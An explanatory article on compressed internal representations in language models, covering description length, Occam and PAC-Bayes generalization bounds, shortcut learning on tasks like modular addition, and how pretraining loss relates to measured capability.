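# Compressed internal representations in language models: how they are identified, and whether they support robust generalization

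## What it means for a model to have a compact internal theory

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The trained model may predict well by using a short rule that covers many cases, or by using many local patterns that each fit some of them. Researchers who study compressed internal representations try to distinguish these possibilities by examining the network's representations, which are patterns of numbers that stand for something about the input. The larger question is whether a compact structure, once found, explains the model's success on inputs unlike its training data.

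The idea is attractive partly because training is itself a kind of compression. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the methods of modern AI as mostly ways to harness one simple process, training a compressor (or equivalently a predictor) on a very large corpus. *I am, myself, a lossy compression* (Conklin) goes further and credits compression with the ability to generalize. A lossless copy keeps every quirk of its source, as a lookup table does, but a lossy copy has to drop detail, so things that play the same role end up close together. A new prompt then lands near old ones that already have sensible continuations.

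That argument works only if the model drops the right detail, and a good score does not show whether it did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks internally, point out that two models with identical outputs may run on entirely different computations, one robust and the other brittle. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a program that could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Few people would say that such a program has a model of the game. The table lacks an "internal theory", which here means a compact structure inside a model that the model uses to produce its answers and reuses across contexts, and that stays correct on unfamiliar inputs.

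### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In OPT-6.7b, an openly available model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. These vectors begin the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

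Each layer makes two additions to the stream. If h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention step. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position, compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then treats every position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalizing step turns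 the scores into probabilities.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and everything earlier components added. This lets researchers ask what each component contributed and gives them two units of analysis.

The basic unit of content in a model's representations is the feature, which Barez and colleagues define as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects related behaviour. This structure is often a direction, and the length of the activation vector along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Single neurons are worse units because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Pushing activations along one well-known direction makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction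 is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

A circuit is the unit of computation. One can draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (or features) and whose edges are flows of information through the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of that graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. One head marks each token with the token that came before it, and the other uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. If a language model contains a short rule, it should look something like a small circuit working on a few features.

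### Three things called compression

Researchers use "compression" for at least three properties of a model, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

The most common sense concerns data. Suppose a sender and a receiver hold the same model. The sender can transmit a text by arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into pieces as wide as the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens. The sender keeps the piece that belongs to the actual next token, cuts that piece in the same way, and so on to the end of the text, then names a number inside the last piece. Likely tokens leave a wide interval, and a wide interval takes few binary digits to pin down. The cost of a text of n tokens is very nearly

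L = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

A token to which the model gave probability one half takes one bit to encode. Dividing L by n gives the cross-entropy loss in bits per token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) stress in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that pretraining minimizes exactly this quantity. They used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its raw size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip.

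But the receiver also needs the model, which brings in the second sense of "compact", how short a description the weights allow. Description length is the number of bits needed to state something exactly under a fixed code. When Delétang and colleagues counted two bytes for each of Llama 2's weights, the compressed size rose from 8.9% to 1,408.9% of the original text, or about fourteen times its size. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran the same kind of test with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on a megabyte of news that appeared after the model's release. The model needed 0.80 bits for each byte of text, against 3.03 for gzip. Including the weights raised the model's total to about 4,800 bits per byte.

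Large models may still contain something compact, because a file of weights gives only an upper limit on description length, and a much shorter recipe might produce the same behaviour. The weights also stay the same size as the text grows, so they make up a smaller share of the total. Greene extrapolated that with about 2.9 gigabytes of similar news, the small model would beat zstd, a newer relative of gzip, even with the weights included. The sender can avoid transmitting the weights altogether if sender and receiver train identical copies of the model in step, so that only the encoded data has to be sent, batch by batch. The figures do show, however, that a low loss does not by itself imply a short description.

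In the third sense, a model's theory is compact if its activations represent inputs using few dimensions or parts. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, fed text from about two dozen datasets to OPT models and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting vectors, which is the number of independent ways they vary. In OPT-6.7b it was roughly ten, out of 4,096 available dimensions. Datasets that the model predicted well also tended to occupy fewer dimensions, but the rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Prediction and dimensionality can also change differently during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), the loss of two model families fell almost steadily, while the range of dimensions in use widened after a warm-up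 phase and later narrowed.

### A worked example: addition modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 shows how much shorter a rule can be than a table of its answers. The operation adds two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps the remainder after division by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs. Each answer is one of 97 values and takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, so a full table of answers takes about 62,000 bits. The rule takes a few lines of code. Its core, "(a + b) % 97", is twelve characters long, or 96 bits at eight bits per character, not counting the programming language itself.

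Here are three possible models of this task, with their standing under each sense of compression.

| Model | Cost of an answer, given the model | Length of description | Dimensions in use inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 97 answers equal probability | 6.6 bits | a line | none |
| Answer table, with the single number 97a + b as the key | 0 bits | about 62,000 bits | 1 |
| The rule, with a separate unit for each possible answer | 0 bits | a few lines | 97 |

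The even guesser is as compact as a model can be, but it is useless. The table and the rule have the same loss, since both assign probability one to the right answer every time. Counting internal dimensions would single out the table as the compact model, because it reduces each input to one number. But it then looks up the answer in a very long list, so it isn't compact in the sense that matters.

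Now suppose only half of the pairs, 4,704 chosen at random, are available for training. A table of their answers takes about 31,000 bits and is correct on every training pair. It has no entries for the other pairs, and a guess there will be right about once in 97 tries. The rule is right on the unseen pairs as well. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition and observed which kind of solution they learn.

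### New samples, changed conditions and shortcuts

The unseen pairs in that example are the same kind of sample as the training pairs, because the split was random. Most formal guarantees that link short descriptions to low error apply to this situation. Robust generalization also requires correct behaviour on inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

The two differ if the training pairs are the 4,753 whose sum is below 97. Plain addition gives the right answer on all of these pairs, and it is shorter than the true rule because it doesn't take a remainder. It would also score perfectly on a test set made from a random tenth of those pairs, but it is wrong on all 4,656 pairs whose sum is 97 or more.

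Plain addition is a shortcut here. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term, using it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) formally defines a shortcut as a setting of the weights whose loss is close to the lowest possible on the training distribution but which does very badly outside it. Its example is an image classifier that passes tests on pictures like those in its training set but fails on pictures of cows indoors.

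When a shortcut is simpler than the correct rule, a preference for simplicity can select the shortcut, which is a problem for the idea that compactness produces robustness. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that sees its whole chain of written reasoning with one that solves each subtask in isolation. On data like the training data, seeing the whole chain does almost no harm. Under changed conditions the first model can fail, because it may have fitted the training data by relying on tokens outside the current subtask. It could have learned the correct rule, but the bias towards simplicity favoured the shortcut.

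A network may also fail because it relies on heuristics rather than a single wrong rule. Heuristics are narrow rules that each cover some inputs and together imitate a general one. For modular addition, these might include one rule for adding zero, another for doubling, and others for sums just above 97. With enough of them, the network would score well on a random test but fail on inputs that none of them covers. Robustness also depends on what changes. The expression "(a + b) % 97" is correct for any choice of input pairs but not if the modulus changes to 101, so anyone claiming that a model generalizes robustly has to specify which changes they mean.

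### The claim in four parts

The statement that a model has a compact internal theory combines four claims, any one of which can be false while the other three are true.

The structure has to be compact, meaning short relative to the cases it covers, as the rule for addition is short compared with a table of 9,409 entries. The method of reading the structure out also has to be simple. Li and colleagues require this of a "world model", their term for an internal state that mirrors the process behind the data, because an elaborate enough decoder can do the computation itself, and researchers may then mistake its work for the network's.

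The model must also use its internal theory to produce its answers. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal state has two parts. One holds an accurate picture of the world, but the later layers take input only from the other. An observer could decode that picture perfectly without learning how the network gets its answers. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examines a practical version of this problem, in which representations form while a model processes a prompt but do not affect its output. Showing that a model uses a representation requires changing the representation and observing what happens to the output. Li and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews and set its value by hand. The network wrote negative text when the value was zero and positive text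 when it was one.

Another test is whether the model reuses the same mechanism across different kinds of input. A model might have one small, working adder for numerals, another for numbers written as words and a third for dates. Each would pass the tests of compactness and use, but the model would be storing the same knowledge three times and would have no adder for a fourth format. Li and colleagues suspect that in general-purpose systems, researchers can hope to find at most a "local" world model, valid for only some of the inputs. Reuse is therefore likely to be a matter of degree. Li and colleagues say the same of use, since many networks probably combine a world model with assorted heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of the behaviour.

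Finally, the structure has to stay correct on unfamiliar inputs, which the other three parts don't ensure. A network that had learned plain addition from the 4,753 small sums could store it compactly, use it for every answer and apply it to both numerals and number words, and still wrongly give 110 for 60 plus 50.

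## What theory says a short description guarantees

For modular addition, a twelve-character rule seems like an obviously better model than a table of answers. The minimum description length principle turns that preference into a method for choosing among the available models. It selects the one that gives the shortest exact description of the data, counting the bits needed to state the model itself. A real regularity shortens the encoding of many data points, so it saves more bits than it takes to state, while a coincidence usually saves fewer.

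### Two codes for a model and its data

In a two-part code, a sender and a receiver both hold the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and the sender wants to transmit the labels y₁, …, yₙ. The sender first states a model h, which takes L(h) bits under a code agreed in advance, and then encodes the labels using the model's probabilities. The best total is

L(two-part) = min over h of [ L(h) + Σ −log₂ p_h(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

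The first term penalizes complicated models and the second penalizes poor fit. For the 4,704 training pairs from addition modulo 97, uniform guessing takes almost no bits to state, but the answers then take about 31,000 bits. A table of the answers moves those 31,000 bits from the second term to the first without reducing the total. The rule takes about 96 bits to state, and the answers then require no additional bits. The rule gives a shorter description than uniform guessing once there are at least fifteen pairs, because fifteen answers at 6.6 bits each take 99 bits.

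For a neural network, L(h) is harder to choose. As Lincen Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out, a code for the weights has to round them to some precision, and the choice of precision affects the result. The prequential code avoids the problem because sender and receiver train identical copies of the network in step, so the sender never transmits weights. They cut the data into blocks B₁, …, B_K, and the sender encodes each block with the model trained on the blocks before it. If θₜ stands for the weights after t blocks, the cost is

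L(preq) = Σ (t = 0 to K−1) Σ (i in Bₜ₊₁) −log₂ p_θₜ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The early blocks take many bits to encode because the model has learned little at that point. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained model, so the total must cover both. A common way to isolate the model's share is to subtract the number of bits the data would take under the final model. The remainder is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. A network that gave every answer equal probability until it learned modular addition after 500 pairs would have a remainder of about 3,300 bits, and one that needed 3,000 pairs would have about 19,800. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in this sense as one that the training procedure learns quickly. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different description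 lengths.

The remainder is only an estimate. Subtracting one code length from another does not produce a message from which anyone could rebuild the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the remainder to measure how much structure a model can extract from a dataset, but describes it as a crude starting point.

### The Occam bound

The link between short descriptions and success on new data comes from counting. At most 2ᵏ models have descriptions of k bits, so if k is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof.

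When a single model is chosen before anyone sees the data and tested on n independently drawn examples, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the sample by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages.

Training, however, picks a model after looking at the sample, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. Let d be the total probability of failure one is willing to accept, and give each model h the share d · 2^(−L(h)). If the code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most d. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to a model's share and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − d,

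test error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n ).

With 100,000 examples and d = 0.05, a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe can have an error rate at most about 0.06 higher on new data than on its training data. For a model that takes 100,000 bits, the bound is about 0.59. At roughly 289,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, the bound reaches 1, and researchers call it vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

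For models with no training errors there is a sharper version, which Chenxiao Yang and colleagues use in their work on recursive reasoning:

test error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n.

For 4,704 random training pairs of numbers modulo 97, the bound limits the 96-bit rule's error rate on new random pairs to 1.5%. For the table, the bound is 460%, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Both fit the training pairs perfectly, so the bounds differ only because the table takes more bits to describe.

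The proof assumes that the code is fixed before anyone sees the data and that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test data. Without the first assumption, one could assign a one-bit description to whichever model fit the data best.

### Reading complexity from the training run

To use the bound on a real network, someone has to find a short enough code for it. Lincen Yang and colleagues propose the prequential regret, which is the prequential cost of the training labels minus their cost under the final model. One can calculate it from the training run alone. Earlier researchers had argued informally that the regret must contain a description of the network, even though every bit in the code encodes a label and none encodes a weight. Lincen Yang's team worked out which description. For training without randomness, they prove that

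average regret ≥ H(θ | X),

where H(θ | X) is the entropy of the trained weights when the inputs stay fixed and the labels vary. It is the average number of bits needed to state the weights to someone who already knows how likely the training procedure is to produce each possible setting. With random training, the bits spent on the randomness itself drop out.

The theorem assumes that the trained model gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign to them by working backwards from the weights. This assumption fails for networks that underfit and for networks that memorize so heavily that the weights reveal the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network, and it is demanding because changing one label usually changes the weights at least slightly.

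The team also derives a limit on test error for a fixed pool of examples split at random into training and test sets. When training involves no randomness, this limit does not rule out any number of test errors. The proof has to account for specifying which split occurred, so it divides the probability threshold by the number of possible splits. Every split, including the one that produces the most test errors, has a probability above this lower threshold, so the proof cannot exclude any of them.

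The empirical result is stronger. The team trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while varying depth, batch size, two forms of regularization and the random seed. Regret had a 0.92 correlation with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with these two measures. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation between regret and the gap was again above 0.9. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which can't be interpreted as a description length because a length can't be negative.

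Regret and the generalization gap agree partly because of how they are defined. A prequential code scores each block before the model trains on it, so its losses are in effect estimates of test loss, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes. Regret subtracts the final training loss from a running series of these estimates, and the generalization gap is a test loss minus a training loss. The experiment shows that regret is useful for predicting the gap without a test set. It is weaker evidence that compactness causes generalization, and it covers only image tasks.

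### Bounds for language models

The basic Occam bound is hard to apply to language models. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 124 million weights. At four bits each, they take about 500 million bits, and the bound would need more than 170 million independent examples to guarantee anything. A language model's examples are also not independent, since neighbouring words depend on each other.

In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues got the first non-vacuous bounds by treating whole documents as the examples and training a model designed to be compressible. Its weights started from random values that can be regenerated from a seed. Training changed them only through a short vector w, which a fixed random projection expanded into low-rank updates of the weight matrices. Describing the model therefore takes only w, rounded to a few levels, and some settings. The usual loss has no upper limit, so the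 team capped it by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

For a compressed GPT-2 small, the theory guaranteed that the model's first choice for the next token would be wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound on its loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. But the compressed model often produced ungrammatical text, and its loss on held-out data was 10.53 bits per token, while an ordinarily trained GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than guessing, so the theory gave no useful guarantee for the model people would actually use.

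*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds by counting tokens instead of documents. A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so the model needs less compression. The bound was still non-vacuous for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, each rounded to between two and four bits. However, the guarantee is narrower. It covers how well the model would do if the next token in each training context were drawn again, but not how well it would do in contexts it has never seen.

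Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-level bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. The main penalty in the earlier bound grew with the square root of C, the model's description length divided by the number of training tokens. In the new bound it grows with C itself, which is smaller when C is below 1. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute. With three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is about 1/9, and the bound guarantees a generalization gap of at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11. The bound therefore allows the loss to nearly double, but in practice the gap is tiny.

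Finzi and colleagues also used the area between the training loss curve and the final loss to estimate how much information the models had absorbed. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If that trend holds, larger models need fewer bits per weight, but at the sizes tested, the estimate was still larger than the number of bits in the rounded weights.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, turned a related idea into a valid code. Rounding charges for every weight whether or not it stores anything, and prequential coding charges for every accident of the training text. Requential coding avoids both with two models. A teacher trains on real text, while the student that is to be compressed trains on text it generates itself. At each step the student produces a numbered list of candidate batches from a shared random seed. The teacher's probabilities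 then determine which candidate to accept, in such a way that the accepted batch looks like a sample from the teacher. The sender transmits only its number. A receiver with the same seed can regenerate the batch and repeat the training step without ever having the teacher. The total cost is close to

L(req) ≈ Σₜ KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ),

where Qₜ and Pₜ are the teacher's and student's distributions at step t. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits one needs to encode samples from Q with a code designed for P. Once the two models agree, further training costs almost nothing.

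For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code came to about one bit per weight. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from an idealized four-bit rounding that loses no accuracy, and they improved as models grew. At the same loss, larger models had shorter codes in total. Qiu and colleagues also found that a model trained on random strings had a very short code, since there was nothing to learn, and that models trained on text had longer codes than models trained on images.

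These PAC-Bayes bounds are the best evidence that large language models are much simpler than their weight counts suggest. But each guarantee applies to the object that was compressed, which differs between studies. In the newest work, that object is a student model distilled from a teacher. The code describes the student's training history rather than its final weights, so information the student later forgets still adds to the total length. The researchers calculated the length of the message without producing it, because finding the accepted batches would take a sender impractically long.

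### The information bottleneck

The bounds so far concern descriptions of weights. The information bottleneck applies a similar idea to activations. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the representation at some layer. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits of information Z contains about X. On this view, a good representation keeps only the information needed to predict Y, so I(X; Z) is small.

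The original theory assumes that the encoder, the map from X to Z, is fixed in advance, which is not true of a trained encoder. Lincen Yang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and others, in which an encoder memorizes the training labels and still looks highly compressed. In modular addition, for example, an encoder could look up each training pair in a stored table and output the answer. The output predicts the training labels perfectly, but it has only 97 possible values, so it carries at most 6.6 bits about the input. I(X; Z) does not count the 31,000 bits of memorized answers stored in the encoder.

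Kawaguchi and others corrected the theory by adding a term for how strongly the encoder depends on the training set. This produced the first rigorous generalization bound based on the bottleneck. Lincen Yang's team then connected the correction to description length. If φ is the trained encoder, Xᵐ the training inputs and Zᵐ their representations, then

I(Xᵐ; Zᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ; Zᵐ | φ) + I(Xᵐ; φ).

The first term on the right is the old bottleneck for a given encoder. The second term, the correction, can't exceed the average number of bits needed to describe the network's weights, so a network with a short description has a small correction. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, adding such a term to a bottleneck measure raised its correlation with the gap in loss from 0.71 to 0.84.

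A network's activations may be compact even when other parts of the network take a very long description, as with the answer table that used a single number as its key.

### Training for the shortest description

One could train networks to have short descriptions, but which regularities count as short depends on the code. A code for weights may give a long description to a pattern that a short program could express. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for a code that avoids this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, so beyond that constant, the measure favours no particular kind of regularity.

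They prove that suitable codes exist for transformers. Their construction sets most of a transformer's weights so that it works as an interpreter, and puts the program to be run in extra vectors at the start of the input. Describing the interpreter takes a fixed number of bits, and the rest of the description is as long as the program. As the number of layers and the length of the input grow, the shortest total description approaches the shortest that any two-part code could achieve, up to a constant that may be large compared with any real dataset.

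The team also derived a version suitable for ordinary gradient training, which rewards weights for clustering around a few shared values. They used it to train models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, and tested them on inputs outside the training range.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the model | Training accuracy | Accuracy outside the training range |
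|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | about 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | about 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective ranks the solutions correctly, since the hand-set one is over three thousand times shorter than the one that training found. But gradient descent from random weights did not find the shorter solution. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of this failure to the clusters of weight values merging into one. So even when a short, correct solution exists and scores better on the training objective, training may produce a long solution that fails outside the training range. This evidence comes from only one small task, and the successful weights were set by hand to compute parity.

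### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

In the parity experiment, the shortest known solution happened to be the right one. The Occam bound does not guarantee this, because it covers only new draws from the training distribution. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues use this limitation to argue against relying on simplicity for robustness.

Let f be the true rule, and suppose a learner returns the shortest rule that agrees with f on every training input. If a shorter rule, r, differs from f only on inputs outside the training set, the learner cannot return f. The Occam bound on error is also lower for r than for f, even though f is the true rule.

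When every training sum is below 97, plain addition fits the data as well as the true rule, which takes the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Plain addition is also shorter. Written as "a + b", it takes 40 bits, while the true rule takes 96. On the 4,753 sums below 97, the sharper bound limits the error of plain addition to about 0.6% and that of the true rule to about 1.5%. Both bounds hold for these sums, but plain addition is wrong on every larger sum, even though it has the better guarantee.

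A shortcut can even be a list of the training inputs to accept. Chenxiao Yang's team describes a rule that accepts only strings that consist of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training inputs are all the strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing those two strings may be shorter than stating the general rule, but the list rejects every longer string that the rule accepts.

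Their main theorem concerns a model that reads a whole chain of reasoning, when the correct next step depends only on the current subproblem. Suppose the model has learned a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that does so by reading the subproblem alone. Then the model must get at least one training subproblem wrong when the surrounding text is removed, even though it answers that subproblem correctly with the text present. Otherwise, the model's rule would also fit the data when given only the subproblem. It would then be shorter than the shortest rule that can do this, which is a contradiction.

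The experiments testing this idea used small six-layer transformers that evaluated arithmetic expressions. The training data contained a planted cue, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer. Models that saw the whole chain scored 100% on new examples of the same kind. When the cue no longer matched the answer, their accuracy fell to 7.0%, and they gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases. Models that saw only the current subproblem were still 87.3% accurate. Across six different cues, models that saw the whole chain never scored above 14.7% after the change. These results are consistent with the argument but do not confirm every step of it, because the experiments measured accuracy and copying, not the lengths of the learned rules.

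The amount of data can change which rule is shortest overall. Marty and colleagues write the expected cost of a rule p, leaving out a part that is the same for all rules, as

cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p),

where N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that p wastes compared with perfect prediction. A robust rule that takes 4,000 more bits to state than a shortcut, but saves 0.1 bit on each example, becomes the cheaper choice after 40,000 examples. If the shortcut makes no mistakes on the training distribution, it wastes nothing and the crossing never comes. That is the situation with plain addition on small sums: a million more small sums wouldn't help, but a few large ones would.

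More data can also make a learner less robust. Suppose a third rule exploits complicated details specific to the training sources. It predicts slightly better than the robust rule but takes more bits to state. With little data the learner picks the simple shortcut, with more data it picks the robust rule, and with more still it picks the complicated rule, which fails on data from a new source. Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with colour as the simple shortcut and a set of watermarks as the complicated one. Across their configurations, the dataset sizes at which networks switched rules correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted, although the networks switched gradually. Real tasks rarely have features that separate so neatly, but the result suggests that a preference for simplicity can either help or harm robustness,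 depending on the amount of data.

### What a total length leaves out

All these results assign a number to a whole model or a whole training run, and we can infer little about the model's parts from that number. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a prequential code to measure what a model learns, and states that the measured information concerns predictive compression rather than anything in the representations. The requential code's message is a list of batch numbers, and someone with the complete list would still not know whether the student contains an adder, or in which layer.

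A model's total description length can be misleading in either direction. A language model that has memorized millions of names and dates will have a long description even if it also contains a perfect 96-bit rule for modular addition. Lotfi and colleagues found signs of such a mixture in 2024, when they compressed models step by step and saw recall of memorized facts deteriorate sooner than recognition of structured patterns. Conversely, a model with a short description may have learned a shortcut such as plain addition. Other measures of whole models, such as entropy and the local learning coefficient, have the same problem. Researchers who apply description length to probes and sparse autoencoders are instead measuring particular representations.

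## Measurements of compression in whole language models

Researchers can measure how compressed a language model is from its predictions, activations or weights, without knowing which concepts it uses. Many of these measures change steadily during training, and any measure that does so will correlate with performance. Cases where two models have the same measured compression but perform differently, or where researchers change the test conditions, matter more for robustness.

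### Prediction of unseen code

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss calculated with natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), so it is measured in nats, and lower is better. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants.

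GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI's models went below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next tokens is 37%. It is 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

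Pachocki proposes this number as a measure of intelligence because he thinks most other methods only use what the compressor has already learned. If he is right, progress in compression should come before progress in everything else. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not lower the number, which fits his distinction between the compressor and the methods that use it.

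Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

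The bend may have less dramatic explanations. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions two possible measurement problems: the held-out dataset is small, and the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. According to the post, the shape of the curve is probably not an artefact, but GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart.

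The models became far more capable during that flat stretch. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compiled for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
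|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The differences among the first three come largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but a lower score than o1 or o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. METR's researchers also found no acceleration in two capability indices to match the one in OpenAI's loss. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

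Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the progress in open models is reflected in their loss. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using only the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in capability scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Ivanov corrected for differences in tokenization and measured loss on text newer than any of the models' training data. Using code, web pages or a mixture of other material made little difference to the results, so OpenAI's choice of code probably matters less than critics feared.

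Loss predicts ability well but incompletely, including when it is measured on newer text. The same loss can result from very different kinds of knowledge. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 nats per token lower than GPT-3.5's. A single rule could produce that gain by saving one nat on 8% of tokens, and so could 8,000 unrelated patterns that each save one nat on one token in 100,000. Average loss doesn't distinguish these cases, but a change in conditions might break some of the 8,000 patterns and leave the rule intact.

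Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loss can be a poor measure of ability. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

### How many dimensions the activations use

Researchers can also measure a model's internal activations, still without looking for any particular concept. The most common such measurement is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of activation vectors varies. Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbouring vectors, because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

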